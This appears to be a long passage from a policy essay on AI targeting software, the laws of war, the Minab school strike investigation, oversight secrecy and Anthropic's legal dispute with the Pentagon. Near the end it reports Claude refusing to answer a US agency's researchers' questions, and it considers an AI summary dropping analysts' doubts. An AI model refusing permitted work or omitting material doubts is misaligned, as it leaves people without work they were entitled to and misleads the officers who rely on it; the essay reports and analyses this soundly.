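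An enemy who stole a complete log could learn which behaviour and sources the software relies on, but the military can limit who sees the log, as it can with readable models. The Pentagon already has to separate secret from public information in its weapons tests. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter about the Pentagon's test office that the law requires an unclassified version of any classified test report the office sends to Congress.

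How much record-keeping slows targeting depends on what people have to enter by hand. Automatic logging takes none of the reviewer's time, and storage is cheap. At a gigabyte per target, one day's records for 1,000 targets would take up one terabyte, which an ordinary hard drive can hold. If reviewers also had to spend 30 seconds typing why they accepted each target, 1,000 targets would take a little over eight hours of staff time, or 25 minutes for each member of a team of 20.

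## What the law of armed conflict requires and where opacity obstructs it

Under the law of armed conflict, the legality of a strike depends largely on what the attackers knew beforehand and what they did to check it. A strike can be a crime without killing anyone, and civilian deaths don't by themselves make it unlawful. If software proposed the target and nobody can tell why, it is harder for the commander, who has to obey the law, and for any later investigator to establish what was known and how it was checked.

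### Which states the rules bind

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. More than 170 states have joined it, including the United Kingdom, Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined it, though all three are parties to the 1949 Conventions, which 196 countries have ratified, according to The Indian Express' *A UN mission says the US likely committed war crimes in Iran*. Those Conventions mainly protect people in enemy hands, such as prisoners, and contain few rules on choosing targets.

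Customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them binding, fills most of the gap because it applies even to states that never joined the Protocol. The United States and Israel dispute some of the Protocol's details but accept that custom requires distinction, proportionality and precautions. These requirements also apply to targets that software recommends.

### Verifying the target

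Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. They need to know what the target is now. A building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a headquarters that became a clinic last year no longer qualifies.

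A recommendation that gives only a category, such as "military storage", leaves out when someone last looked at the building and what they saw, so the commander can't tell whether anyone has verified the target.

When the United Kingdom joined the Protocol, it defined "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking account of all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. So the duty is stricter for a strike planned over several days than for one by troops under fire. If a reviewer could have opened the original record with one click, it is hard to argue that checking it was infeasible. Checking may have been impossible that day if the software never stored the record, but the people who bought and configured the software could have made sure it did.

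### Treating people as civilians in case of doubt

If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat them as one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for buildings that normally have a civilian use, such as schools. The Protocol doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. The United Kingdom applies the presumption for people only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. The US Department of Defense used to deny that customary law contained such a presumption, but since 2023 its law of war manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates otherwise.

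A commander can't tell from a confidence score how much doubt there is, because the score may not be calibrated. In the invented example of an agency that scores a million people, only 48 per cent of those it flagged were members of the armed group. An officer who saw only a name on the list might feel quite sure about it, but could hardly claim to have no doubt after learning that figure.

Software can therefore keep the presumption from taking effect without anyone deciding to ignore it. If a database drops an analyst's doubts, the next reader has no reason to question the entry or apply the rule that should protect the building.

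A suspicion score may also predict something other than whether someone is a lawful target. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, says attackers may also target members of an armed group at any time if their continuous role is to fight, which excludes the group's cooks, clerks and fundraisers. The United States takes a broader view and treats membership itself as enough. A model trained to find people "associated" with Hamas could find them accurately and still flag many people whom the ICRC considers civilians. A commander can't tell whether a flag has any legal meaning without knowing whom the developers counted as members in the training data.

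### Weighing the expected harm

To judge proportionality, a commander must estimate how many civilians an attack will harm and what it will achieve. There is no agreed way to weigh one against the other, so the decision always depends partly on judgement. That judgement must be about the specific attack, but software can replace the facts of the case with an average.

+972 Magazine's investigation of Lavender describes such a calculation. Its sources said that Israeli software estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house with ten residents was counted as holding five. But families tend to leave or stay together. Suppose that 50 of 100 such houses are empty and 50 still hold ten people each. The estimate of five is then right on average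 but wrong for every house. A commander relying on it will expect half the deaths that an attack on an occupied house would cause, and the underestimate will be greater if displaced relatives have moved in.

The sources also said that the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant Lavender marked. A fixed allowance is hard to reconcile with the proportionality rule, because the military advantage of killing a junior militant varies from day to day. The Israeli military said its procedures require officers to assess each target individually.

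Wrong identifications affect both sides of the proportionality comparison. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes on suspected fighters and expects two bystanders to die in each. If ten of the suspects are civilians, the expected civilian deaths are 210, not 200, and ten of the strikes bring no military advantage. An officer who considers one strike at a time and assumes the identification is right will miss both effects.

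### Other precautions

Even when the target is lawful, attackers must choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. They must give an effective warning if circumstances permit, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

These duties require the commander to choose between alternatives, but a ranked list of targets may not show that a building is empty at night or that a smaller bomb would be enough. The duty to call off an attack also depends on someone watching for changes, and a detector with no class for children won't alert anyone when some walk into view.

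Software could also help commanders take precautions. If a program can search for nearby schools in seconds, the search is feasible, and a commander who doesn't run it may have failed to take a precaution that the law requires. As the tools improve, the duty of care may become stricter for armed forces that have them.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Only a minority of the parties are known to have a formal procedure for doing so. The United States has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, before the Protocol existed, but doesn't accept that customary international law obliges it to.

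It isn't clear that a program such as Maven needs legal review as a weapon or method of warfare. It marks a map with yellow boxes and doesn't itself injure anyone, so a government could classify it as an information system and skip the review. But "method of warfare" ordinarily refers to how forces fight, and choosing targets is a large part of that. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued for reviewing decision-support software. Otherwise, a state would have to review a missile but not the program that suggested its target.

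A lawyer reviewing a bomb can study its blast radius and typical miss distance, which are much the same in any country. A detector's error rate, however, depends on the terrain, the threshold and how rare the target is. The lawyer could reasonably approve a detector for finding tanks in open desert, with a set threshold and an analyst who checks each box. That approval wouldn't cover the same detector in a snowy town, or an updated version of it. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders rarely learn what conditions the lawyers set.

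### The reasonable commander

Courts judge a commander's decision by the information reasonably available at the time, not by what turned out to be true. This principle is often called the Rendulic rule, after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he wrongly expected Soviet troops to pursue him. An American tribunal in Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948 because he had honestly believed the destruction was necessary, but convicted him of other crimes.

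Later courts have put more weight on reasonableness. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in the case of Stanislav Galić, a commander in the siege of Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges considered what a reasonably well-informed person in his position would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available". Under this test, a commander can't avoid responsibility by ignoring information he could have used.

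An opaque tool could help a commander's defence or damage it. The commander could argue that the army had tested the software, superiors had approved it, it had usually been right, and nothing on the screen suggested a problem. The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows that such an argument can succeed. In 2000, a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor recommended against an investigation, reasoning that the aircrew and senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible because another agency had given them the wrong information. A commander misled by software might be excused on the same grounds.

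But the same committee wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence about targets, and must direct forces to use available technical means to identify them. A commander who relies on a program without knowing its error rate or whether its data are current may have failed in that duty even before the program makes its first recommendation.

Which argument is better depends on what the commander knew about the tool and what else the commander could have done. Suppose a commander knows that the software misidentifies one person in ten, and that a ten-minute check would catch most of the mistakes. The check is feasible before a planned strike on a man asleep at home, and a commander who skips it chooses to accept the errors. There may not be time for it if the software has flagged a launcher that is about to fire.

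The hardest case is an officer who approves a strike without knowing the software's error rate, because nobody has measured it or someone senior has withheld it. That officer may have acted reasonably on what they knew. If so, the fault lies higher up, with whoever put the software into use without giving such officers an error rate, and investigators have to look beyond the strike to a procurement decision made perhaps two years earlier.

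### State responsibility and criminal guilt

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if they exceed their orders. Nobody has to identify the individual who made the mistake or, in most cases, prove a guilty mind. A state that breaks the rules owes reparation. Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the rule of distinction if it attacks a civilian building through an honest and reasonable mistake, so the quality of the verification matters for state responsibility as well.

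Criminal guilt is individual, and prosecutors must prove the accused's state of mind beyond reasonable doubt. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), the accused must generally have meant to cause the result or known that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have interpreted this knowledge requirement as virtual certainty. In the Galić case, the Yugoslav tribunal applied a lower standard, holding that recklessness, but not negligence, was enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

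After the Belgrade bombing, the United States paid China $28 million for the embassy and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded several others, but nobody stood trial.

Software widens the gap between the two kinds of responsibility because it divides the work among more people. The table gives an invented case in which an army bombs a school that used to be a barracks.

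| Person | What they know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's engineer | The detector can't tell schools from barracks | Where the army will use it |
| Intelligence analyst | The database entry is seven years old | That anyone plans to attack the site |
| Reviewer | There was only a minute for the check | How old the entry is |
| Commander | The software and the reviewer recommended the target | That nobody has looked at the building recently |

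The analyst, the reviewer and the commander together have every fact needed to foresee the mistake, but none of them could foresee it alone. A criminal court won't normally add up what several people knew and attribute the total to one of them. State responsibility avoids this problem because all three act for the state.

Other routes to a conviction are narrow. Commanders can be guilty of crimes their subordinates commit if they should have known about them and did nothing, but a program can't count as a subordinate who committed a crime. The ICC can't try companies. It can try their employees, but under the Rome Statute a person who assists a crime is generally guilty only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and an engineer who just wanted to sell a good detector did not act for that purpose.

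### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that even complete evidence might not identify a responsible person, because there may not be one. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias reasoned that we hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do. A machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour, so eventually neither its maker nor its operator can predict it. He concluded that nobody would then be responsible for what it does.

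Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined a weapon that commits an atrocity by its own decision, and considered who might deserve the blame. The programmers may have warned that the system could make mistakes, and they can't determine what it will choose. The officer who sent it into battle didn't choose the victims either. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought a war could be fought justly only if someone could justly be held responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

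The usual reply is that officers who deploy a machine they know is unpredictable are at fault for taking that risk. A man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is at fault even if he didn't know which child it would bite. Sparrow anticipated part of this reply, and thought it unfair to blame officers for a machine's choices if the machine really makes its own. But that doesn't excuse their decision to deploy it.

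I expect few people would deny that the decision to deploy bad software deserves blame when the risk was obvious. Blame is harder to justify when the risk looked small. It also tends to be for a lesser fault, because recklessly deploying bad software is wrong but not the same wrong as setting out to kill civilians.

The original argument doesn't fit decision-support systems well, because a person approves each target and a detector with frozen weights doesn't change itself in the field as Matthias's machines do. Someone can nearly always be blamed, and the danger may be blaming the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. An officer with 20 seconds for each name would be a good example. Punishing that officer would formally close the responsibility gap without holding the people who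 set the pace responsible.

### The UN finding on Minab

Outsiders have had to investigate the American strike on the school in Minab without any access to the software or the people who used it. On 17 September 2026 the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts created by the UN Human Rights Council, published its findings on the attack. Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that the mission had written to Washington three times without getting a reply. The Council scheduled a debate on the report for 21 September.

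The mission interviewed 73 people inside and outside Iran and studied satellite images, photographs and videos, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. It attributed the attack to the United States largely because of the weapons used. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* notes that only the United States, among the parties to the war, has Tomahawk missiles.

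The mission then compared the checks the attackers should have made with the evidence anyone could have seen. Besides the wall and the playgrounds, it cited a school sign, murals for children, and satellite images that appeared to show children in the courtyard before the strike. It found that the United States had neither updated its targeting databases nor verified that the building was a military objective. In its view, this "went beyond mere negligence", because the attackers were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly.

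The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* points out that the mission is not a court and that its finding isn't legally binding. The Pentagon told reporters that its own investigation was still under way. The State Department dismissed the findings on the ground that the United States had left the Human Rights Council.

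The verification part of the finding is well supported, and the software's opacity did little to obstruct it. To show that the attackers failed to do everything feasible, the mission had to show that a check was possible and would have revealed the school, but it didn't need to know how Maven ranked the site. Human Rights Watch, in *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026), had already said in March that the United States apparently failed to take all feasible precautions. Amnesty International UK's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* reports that Amnesty's own inquiry reached the same conclusion.

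The part about the attackers' state of mind is weaker. According to N1's *UN o američkim ratnim zločinima*, the mission equated recklessness with *dolus eventualis*, a term from continental European law for foreseeing that something may happen and accepting it. It cited the failure to update the databases, and statements by President Trump and his defense secretary that dismissed legal limits on the use of force. Those statements may show that leaders cared little about civilian harm in general, but not that anyone who handled this target suspected it was a school. The officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry to Bloomberg said people along the chain were highly confident it was still a military site. If so, it isn't obvious who was aware of the risk. CNN's report that senior officers had received warnings about old intelligence would help to answer this, but outsiders can't see who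 read the warnings.

The mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the missiles hadn't gone astray. Truthout overstates this as a finding of intent to strike a civilian target, because attackers can aim at a building without knowing what is in it. The mission has drawn this distinction elsewhere. It found that Israel had committed the crime of "intentionally" directing attacks against a civilian object in the June 2025 war, as the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN Fact-Finding Mission Warns Iran's Human Rights Crisis Could Worsen* (2026) records, but it chose a different crime for Minab.

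Some lawyers critical of the war were unpersuaded by the UN fact-finding mission's analysis. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's reasoning, although it calls the attack on Iran an act of aggression and says the United States undoubtedly committed war crimes in the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, is more sympathetic but thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

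One difficulty is that "indiscriminate" usually describes an attack that isn't aimed at anything in particular, or one with a weapon too imprecise for the place. The missiles at Minab hit the building they were meant to hit. The mission's view makes sense if attackers who haven't checked what a building is can't claim to be aiming at a military objective. But a defence lawyer would dispute that reading, under which a bad enough mistake about a target could make a precise attack indiscriminate.

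The mission could assess the second strike in the report, on a sports centre in Lamerd on the same day, without knowing what the attackers believed. It found that the missile scattered tungsten pellets too widely for a residential area, whatever the target was. It did have to establish who fired the missile, since US Central Command denies responsibility and has said that the weapon looked like an Iranian cruise missile.

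Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law is not suited to giving the public the legal clarity it wants immediately after an attack that kills civilians. Minab was close to the best case for outside investigators, because the evidence against treating the site as a target was painted on its walls, yet they still took more than six months to reach a disputed conclusion. When software picks out a man from his phone records, investigators have no comparable evidence. His neighbours can testify that he drove a lorry, but only the attacker knows which calls and journeys produced his score, and whether a reasonable officer would have recognised it as misleading.

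A prosecution looks unlikely in any case. The law professor Heidi Matthews said in an interview for Tehran Times' *AI is shortening the “kill chain” in Iran war* that the International Criminal Court isn't currently an option because neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the Rome Statute.

### Whether existing law is enough

Almost everyone agrees that existing law applies to targeting software. In talks on autonomous weapons, the United States has argued for years that this law is also adequate, and it has preferred voluntary principles to a new treaty. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt made a similar case in 2013, when campaigners began to call for a ban. He argued that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already prohibit the uses people fear.

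The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restrict all others. Others would keep the existing rules for attackers and change what happens after an attack. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed "war torts", under which states would have to compensate victims even if nobody had committed a crime. This would suit cases where opacity hides the attackers' state of mind, because victims wouldn't have to prove it, though they would still have to show whose weapon it was.

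For decision support, the rules seem to me adequate in most respects. An officer who really verified each target, resolved doubts in favour of civilians and estimated the harm house by house would avoid most of the failures described so far. But the law lacks a clear duty to keep the records that would show whether the officer did this.

### The treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

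The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a vote of a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

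Even a strong treaty might not cover decision-support systems, because the talks concern weapons that attack without a human approving the strike, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. As far as the public record shows, people approved the school in Minab as a target and supplied the coordinates the Tomahawks flew to, so none of the proposed prohibitions would have applied.

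There are practical reasons to limit a treaty to autonomous weapons. States can't yet agree on weapons that attack by themselves, and "decision support" could include anything from Lavender to a weather forecast. Broader restrictions might also cover tools that warn about nearby hospitals. But armed forces could easily comply with the narrower treaty by adding an officer who clicks "accept" every few seconds to an autonomous weapon and calling the result decision support. To prevent this, the treaty would have to define how much a human must know and check before the approval counts.

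The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a voluntary agreement that the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It applies to decision-support systems as well as weapons. It calls for the data, design and documentation of military AI to be transparent and auditable, but only for a state's own defence personnel.

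## How secrecy limits legislatures, inspectors and regulators

Armed forces keep most of their targeting secret, so a few officials with security clearances have to check it on the public's behalf. In the United States these are mainly members of congressional committees, government lawyers, and the inspectors general who investigate departments from the inside. Ashley Deeks, who coined the term "double black box", thinks AI will make their work harder.

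### What the second black box adds

Government secrecy and opaque models can both hinder a congressional committee that asks why a drone killed a certain man. Officials can refuse to answer in public because the information is classified. In a closed session, they might truthfully reply that a program gave him a high score and they don't know why.

In *Losing public law values*, a Miller Center excerpt from her 2025 book, Deeks describes the effect on legality. A lawyer can ask a human planner which facts mattered, but will find it much harder to learn which facts influenced a model's output. The lawyer may also be unable to trace the training data, especially if a contractor supplied the model, and might never find out if an agency collected some of that data without a required warrant.

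Deeks also expects power to shift from lawyers to engineers, who build values into a model when they choose its initial weights and the outcomes it should prioritise. Initial weights are a poor example because developers usually set them at random, but engineers' other choices, such as whom to label a member of an armed group, can decide a legal question before any lawyer sees it.

Officials can misdescribe even ordinary software. Deeks recalls that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked, and misinformed the court that supervises them. That case didn't involve AI, and she expects such mistakes to become common with neural networks.

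Deeks calls the effect on accountability "double unaccountability". After a drone strike, outsiders often can't tell whether the Pentagon or the CIA carried it out. If software contributed, they also can't tell whether to blame the developer, the people who chose the data or the officer who approved the target. Volvo avoids part of this problem by accepting responsibility in advance for accidents caused by its self-driving cars, but she notes that few others have done the same.

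Officials are also supposed to justify their decisions, and "the model flagged him" isn't a reason a committee can assess. But they could still justify using the model by giving its error rate, explaining why they thought that rate was acceptable, and describing what a person checked before the strike. They are obliged to do this even when the model is opaque.

### Committees, inspectors and whistleblowers

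Members of Congress can question officials in secret and cut a programme's funding, but they have few staff who understand the technology. Officials may not understand it either. Deeks cites the National Security Commission on AI, an expert group created by Congress, whose staff interviewed many people who "freely admit they do not understand basic AI concepts". The commission finished its work in 2021, so officials' understanding may have improved since then.

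Lawmakers can see the same secret evidence and still disagree about what it shows. In December 2025 they watched a secret video of an American strike on survivors from an alleged drug boat in the Caribbean. KIOS's *Top admiral briefs lawmakers on boat strike as watchdog faults Hegseth* (2025) reports that Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, saw two people "in clear distress" on a wrecked vessel. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, saw two men trying to turn the boat over so they could "stay in the fight". The public couldn't see the video and had to rely on these conflicting accounts. Lawmakers who disagreed about a suspicion score wouldn't have a video to examine.

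Inspectors general can read classified files and question staff under oath. On the day of those briefings, the Pentagon's inspector general published a report finding that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had broken department policy by discussing air strikes in Yemen on the messaging app Signal. The top Republican and top Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the inquiry. But the law lets a defense secretary block an inspector general's investigation to protect national security. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and Donald Trump dismissed the Pentagon's in January 2025.

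Whistleblowers can report classified wrongdoing to an inspector general or a congressional committee, but only if they recognise it. An analyst would know something was wrong on hearing a commander order an attack on a family, but probably not on seeing a score of 87 beside a name. Software also reduces the number of potential whistleblowers. With Maven, a cell of about 20 people can do work that once took 2,000.

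Deeks suggests that AI may weaken leaks as a check on the government. But leaks have been the public's main source of information about the Pentagon's inquiry in the case of the school in Minab. Officials could tell reporters what went wrong because the central mistake, an old database entry, was easy to understand. They would have had less to leak if the cause had been an unexplained output from a neural network.

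### The withheld report on Minab

Within a week of the strike on 28 February 2026, the military had finished the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated that American forces had hit the school. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always carries out a third stage, a review of all the imagery and intelligence. By early July, nobody had asked the agency for that review.

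On 11 March more than 40 senators wrote to Hegseth to ask what the intended target was, whether there was a no-strike list, and whether the military had used AI tools in targeting. They wanted answers within a week. The next day more than 150 members of the House of Representatives wrote about the wider civilian toll. Truthout's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026), an article highly critical of the administration, says that neither group received a substantive response.

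The senators' question about AI had a yes-or-no answer, so the opacity of neural networks can't explain why it went unanswered. Democrats led both letters, but they couldn't issue subpoenas on their own because their party controlled neither chamber.

Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the inquiry was "complex" because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base, according to The Straits Times' *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Satellite images had shown years earlier that a wall separated the school from the base.

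On 13 July another group of Democratic senators asked for the full findings and an unclassified version for the public. Güldoğan (2026), in *US Democratic senators demand Pentagon release investigation into deadly Iran school strike*, reports that they set a deadline of 20 July. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was ongoing.

A US official told CNN that the Pentagon's investigation replaced the usual third stage because an incident this serious needed people from outside Central Command. The official said it took longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Both explanations are plausible, given what is known about the database. But one of Cohen's sources said the Defense Intelligence Agency could have done its review at the same time.

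The explanation looks weaker after an October Bloomberg article, published in The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It reported that advisers to Hegseth had told Pentagon staff they intended to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. Officials also said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. No one had made a final decision on timing, and the Pentagon still called the investigation ongoing. The elections took place on 3 November, and the report was still secret on 26 November.

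Members of both chambers tried to use the annual defence bill to force the release of the Pentagon's investigation into civilian harm. The House Armed Services Committee's version would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could keep saying that the investigation isn't complete, so a fixed date would be harder to evade. Even if the committee received the report, the public might still not see it. The Senate's draft would require the release of this and other investigations into civilian harm. In mid-October negotiators were still working on the final bill.

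Secrecy also kept information from people inside the military. According to Cohen, Central Command "locked down" the interviews with those involved in the strike and let only a handful of officers see them. This can be justified, for example to stop witnesses from adjusting their accounts to match. But commanders were still attacking Iran, and Cohen's sources said the interviews could have helped them avoid similar mistakes.

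The Pentagon handled the 2021 Kabul strike differently. About nine weeks after the strike, Lieutenant General Sami Said presented his findings to reporters. He said the full report had to stay classified because it described sources, methods and tactics (Department of Defense, *Pentagon Press Secretary John F. Kirby*), but he still told the public what had gone wrong and what he recommended. Minab is a bigger case involving more agencies, but nothing known about it rules out a similar briefing.

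### Laws that exempt military AI

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators powers to demand documents and fine companies, but Article 2 excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether a public body or a private company does the work. According to the Act's preamble, these systems are excluded because national security is the responsibility of the member states and international law is a better framework for military AI.

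Software with both civilian and military uses falls partly under the Act. If a company sells the same ship detector to ports and navies, it must comply, but the navy's use of the detector is exempt. If the company builds a version only for the navy, that version is also exempt.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights has an even broader exemption. Article 3 states, "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Countries also don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The national security exemption would probably cover intelligence agencies that score people from their phone records.

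The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its 2023 version counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person selects the target and the weapon then engages it. Such a weapon may include software for "cueing potential targets to operators" or ranking them, so the directive covers decision support built into a weapon, but probably not a separate program such as the Maven Smart System. The directive's special review by senior officials is mainly for autonomous weapons.

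The two European texts exclude decision-support software because it is military, and the American directive largely excludes it because it isn't a weapon. The voluntary Political Declaration does cover it, but has no inspectors. A government could cover such software with a rule for any program that proposes people or places to attack, whether or not the software is attached to a weapon.

### Contractors and trade secrets

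Companies that build these systems add another kind of secrecy. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but not from a contractor. If the agency holds a contractor's documents, it can still withhold trade secrets and confidential business information. In a 2019 case about food stamp sales, the Supreme Court made withholding easier by dropping the requirement to show that disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm.

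The public usually can't read the contracts either. Deeks cites reports that some companies working on programmes such as Maven sold the Pentagon unremarkable technology by describing it in military jargon. A competitor or an academic might have noticed this if they could have examined the product.

Responsibility is also split between companies. Anthropic trains Claude, but since March 2025 the Pentagon has used a special version, Claude Gov, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. If Claude leaves an analyst's doubts out of a summary, Anthropic can't see the original file. Palantir has said that it isn't responsible for the data in Maven. The Pentagon has the data but may know little about how Anthropic trained the model.

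An inspector could ask for at least one record, the risk score that Claude Gov records for each prompt. Anthropic can't read these scores, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), but an inspector with clearance could presumably get them from the government. The scores wouldn't explain a strike, but they might help show when staff had used the model.

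### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also set conditions on how a military uses its product. Google left Maven, and the programme continued without it. Anthropic instead wanted to keep working with the Pentagon under two restrictions.

Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed them to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

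Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, it objected to the word "lawful" because it believed AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, so a use could be legal and still dangerous. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

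The Pentagon didn't want a company to have a veto over military operations. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that many other suppliers had never raised them. Thayer (2026) defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argues that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but a supplier of essential software creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. This concern is serious because commanders need to know before an operation whether a tool will work.

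The administration went much further than choosing another supplier. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced a ban on defence contractors doing any business with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws meant to protect the government from threats such as sabotaged software. He had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would instead have treated Claude as essential to national security.

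Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and had stopped relying on its earlier claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude once the military had installed it.

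On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law covers manipulation by "any person", while the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The majority decided that the government didn't have to show malice. It also found that Hegseth had acted because contract talks failed, not because Anthropic had criticised the government. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

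Steptoe also describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential Pentagon operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The refusal to answer researchers appears to be a problem that arose at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. According to the California ruling, Anthropic worked promptly to fix it. The account of Anthropic's objection to a Pentagon operation is hard to reconcile with Amodei's public statement that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations".

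The model's opacity helped the Pentagon's case. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing. Unpredictability is a good reason to be careful with a language model, but competitors' models are unpredictable too. The Pentagon will face the same problem with whichever model replaces Claude, possibly with fewer contractual limits on its use.

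On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that companies couldn't keep their safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to such a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The California ruling still blocks the other designation.

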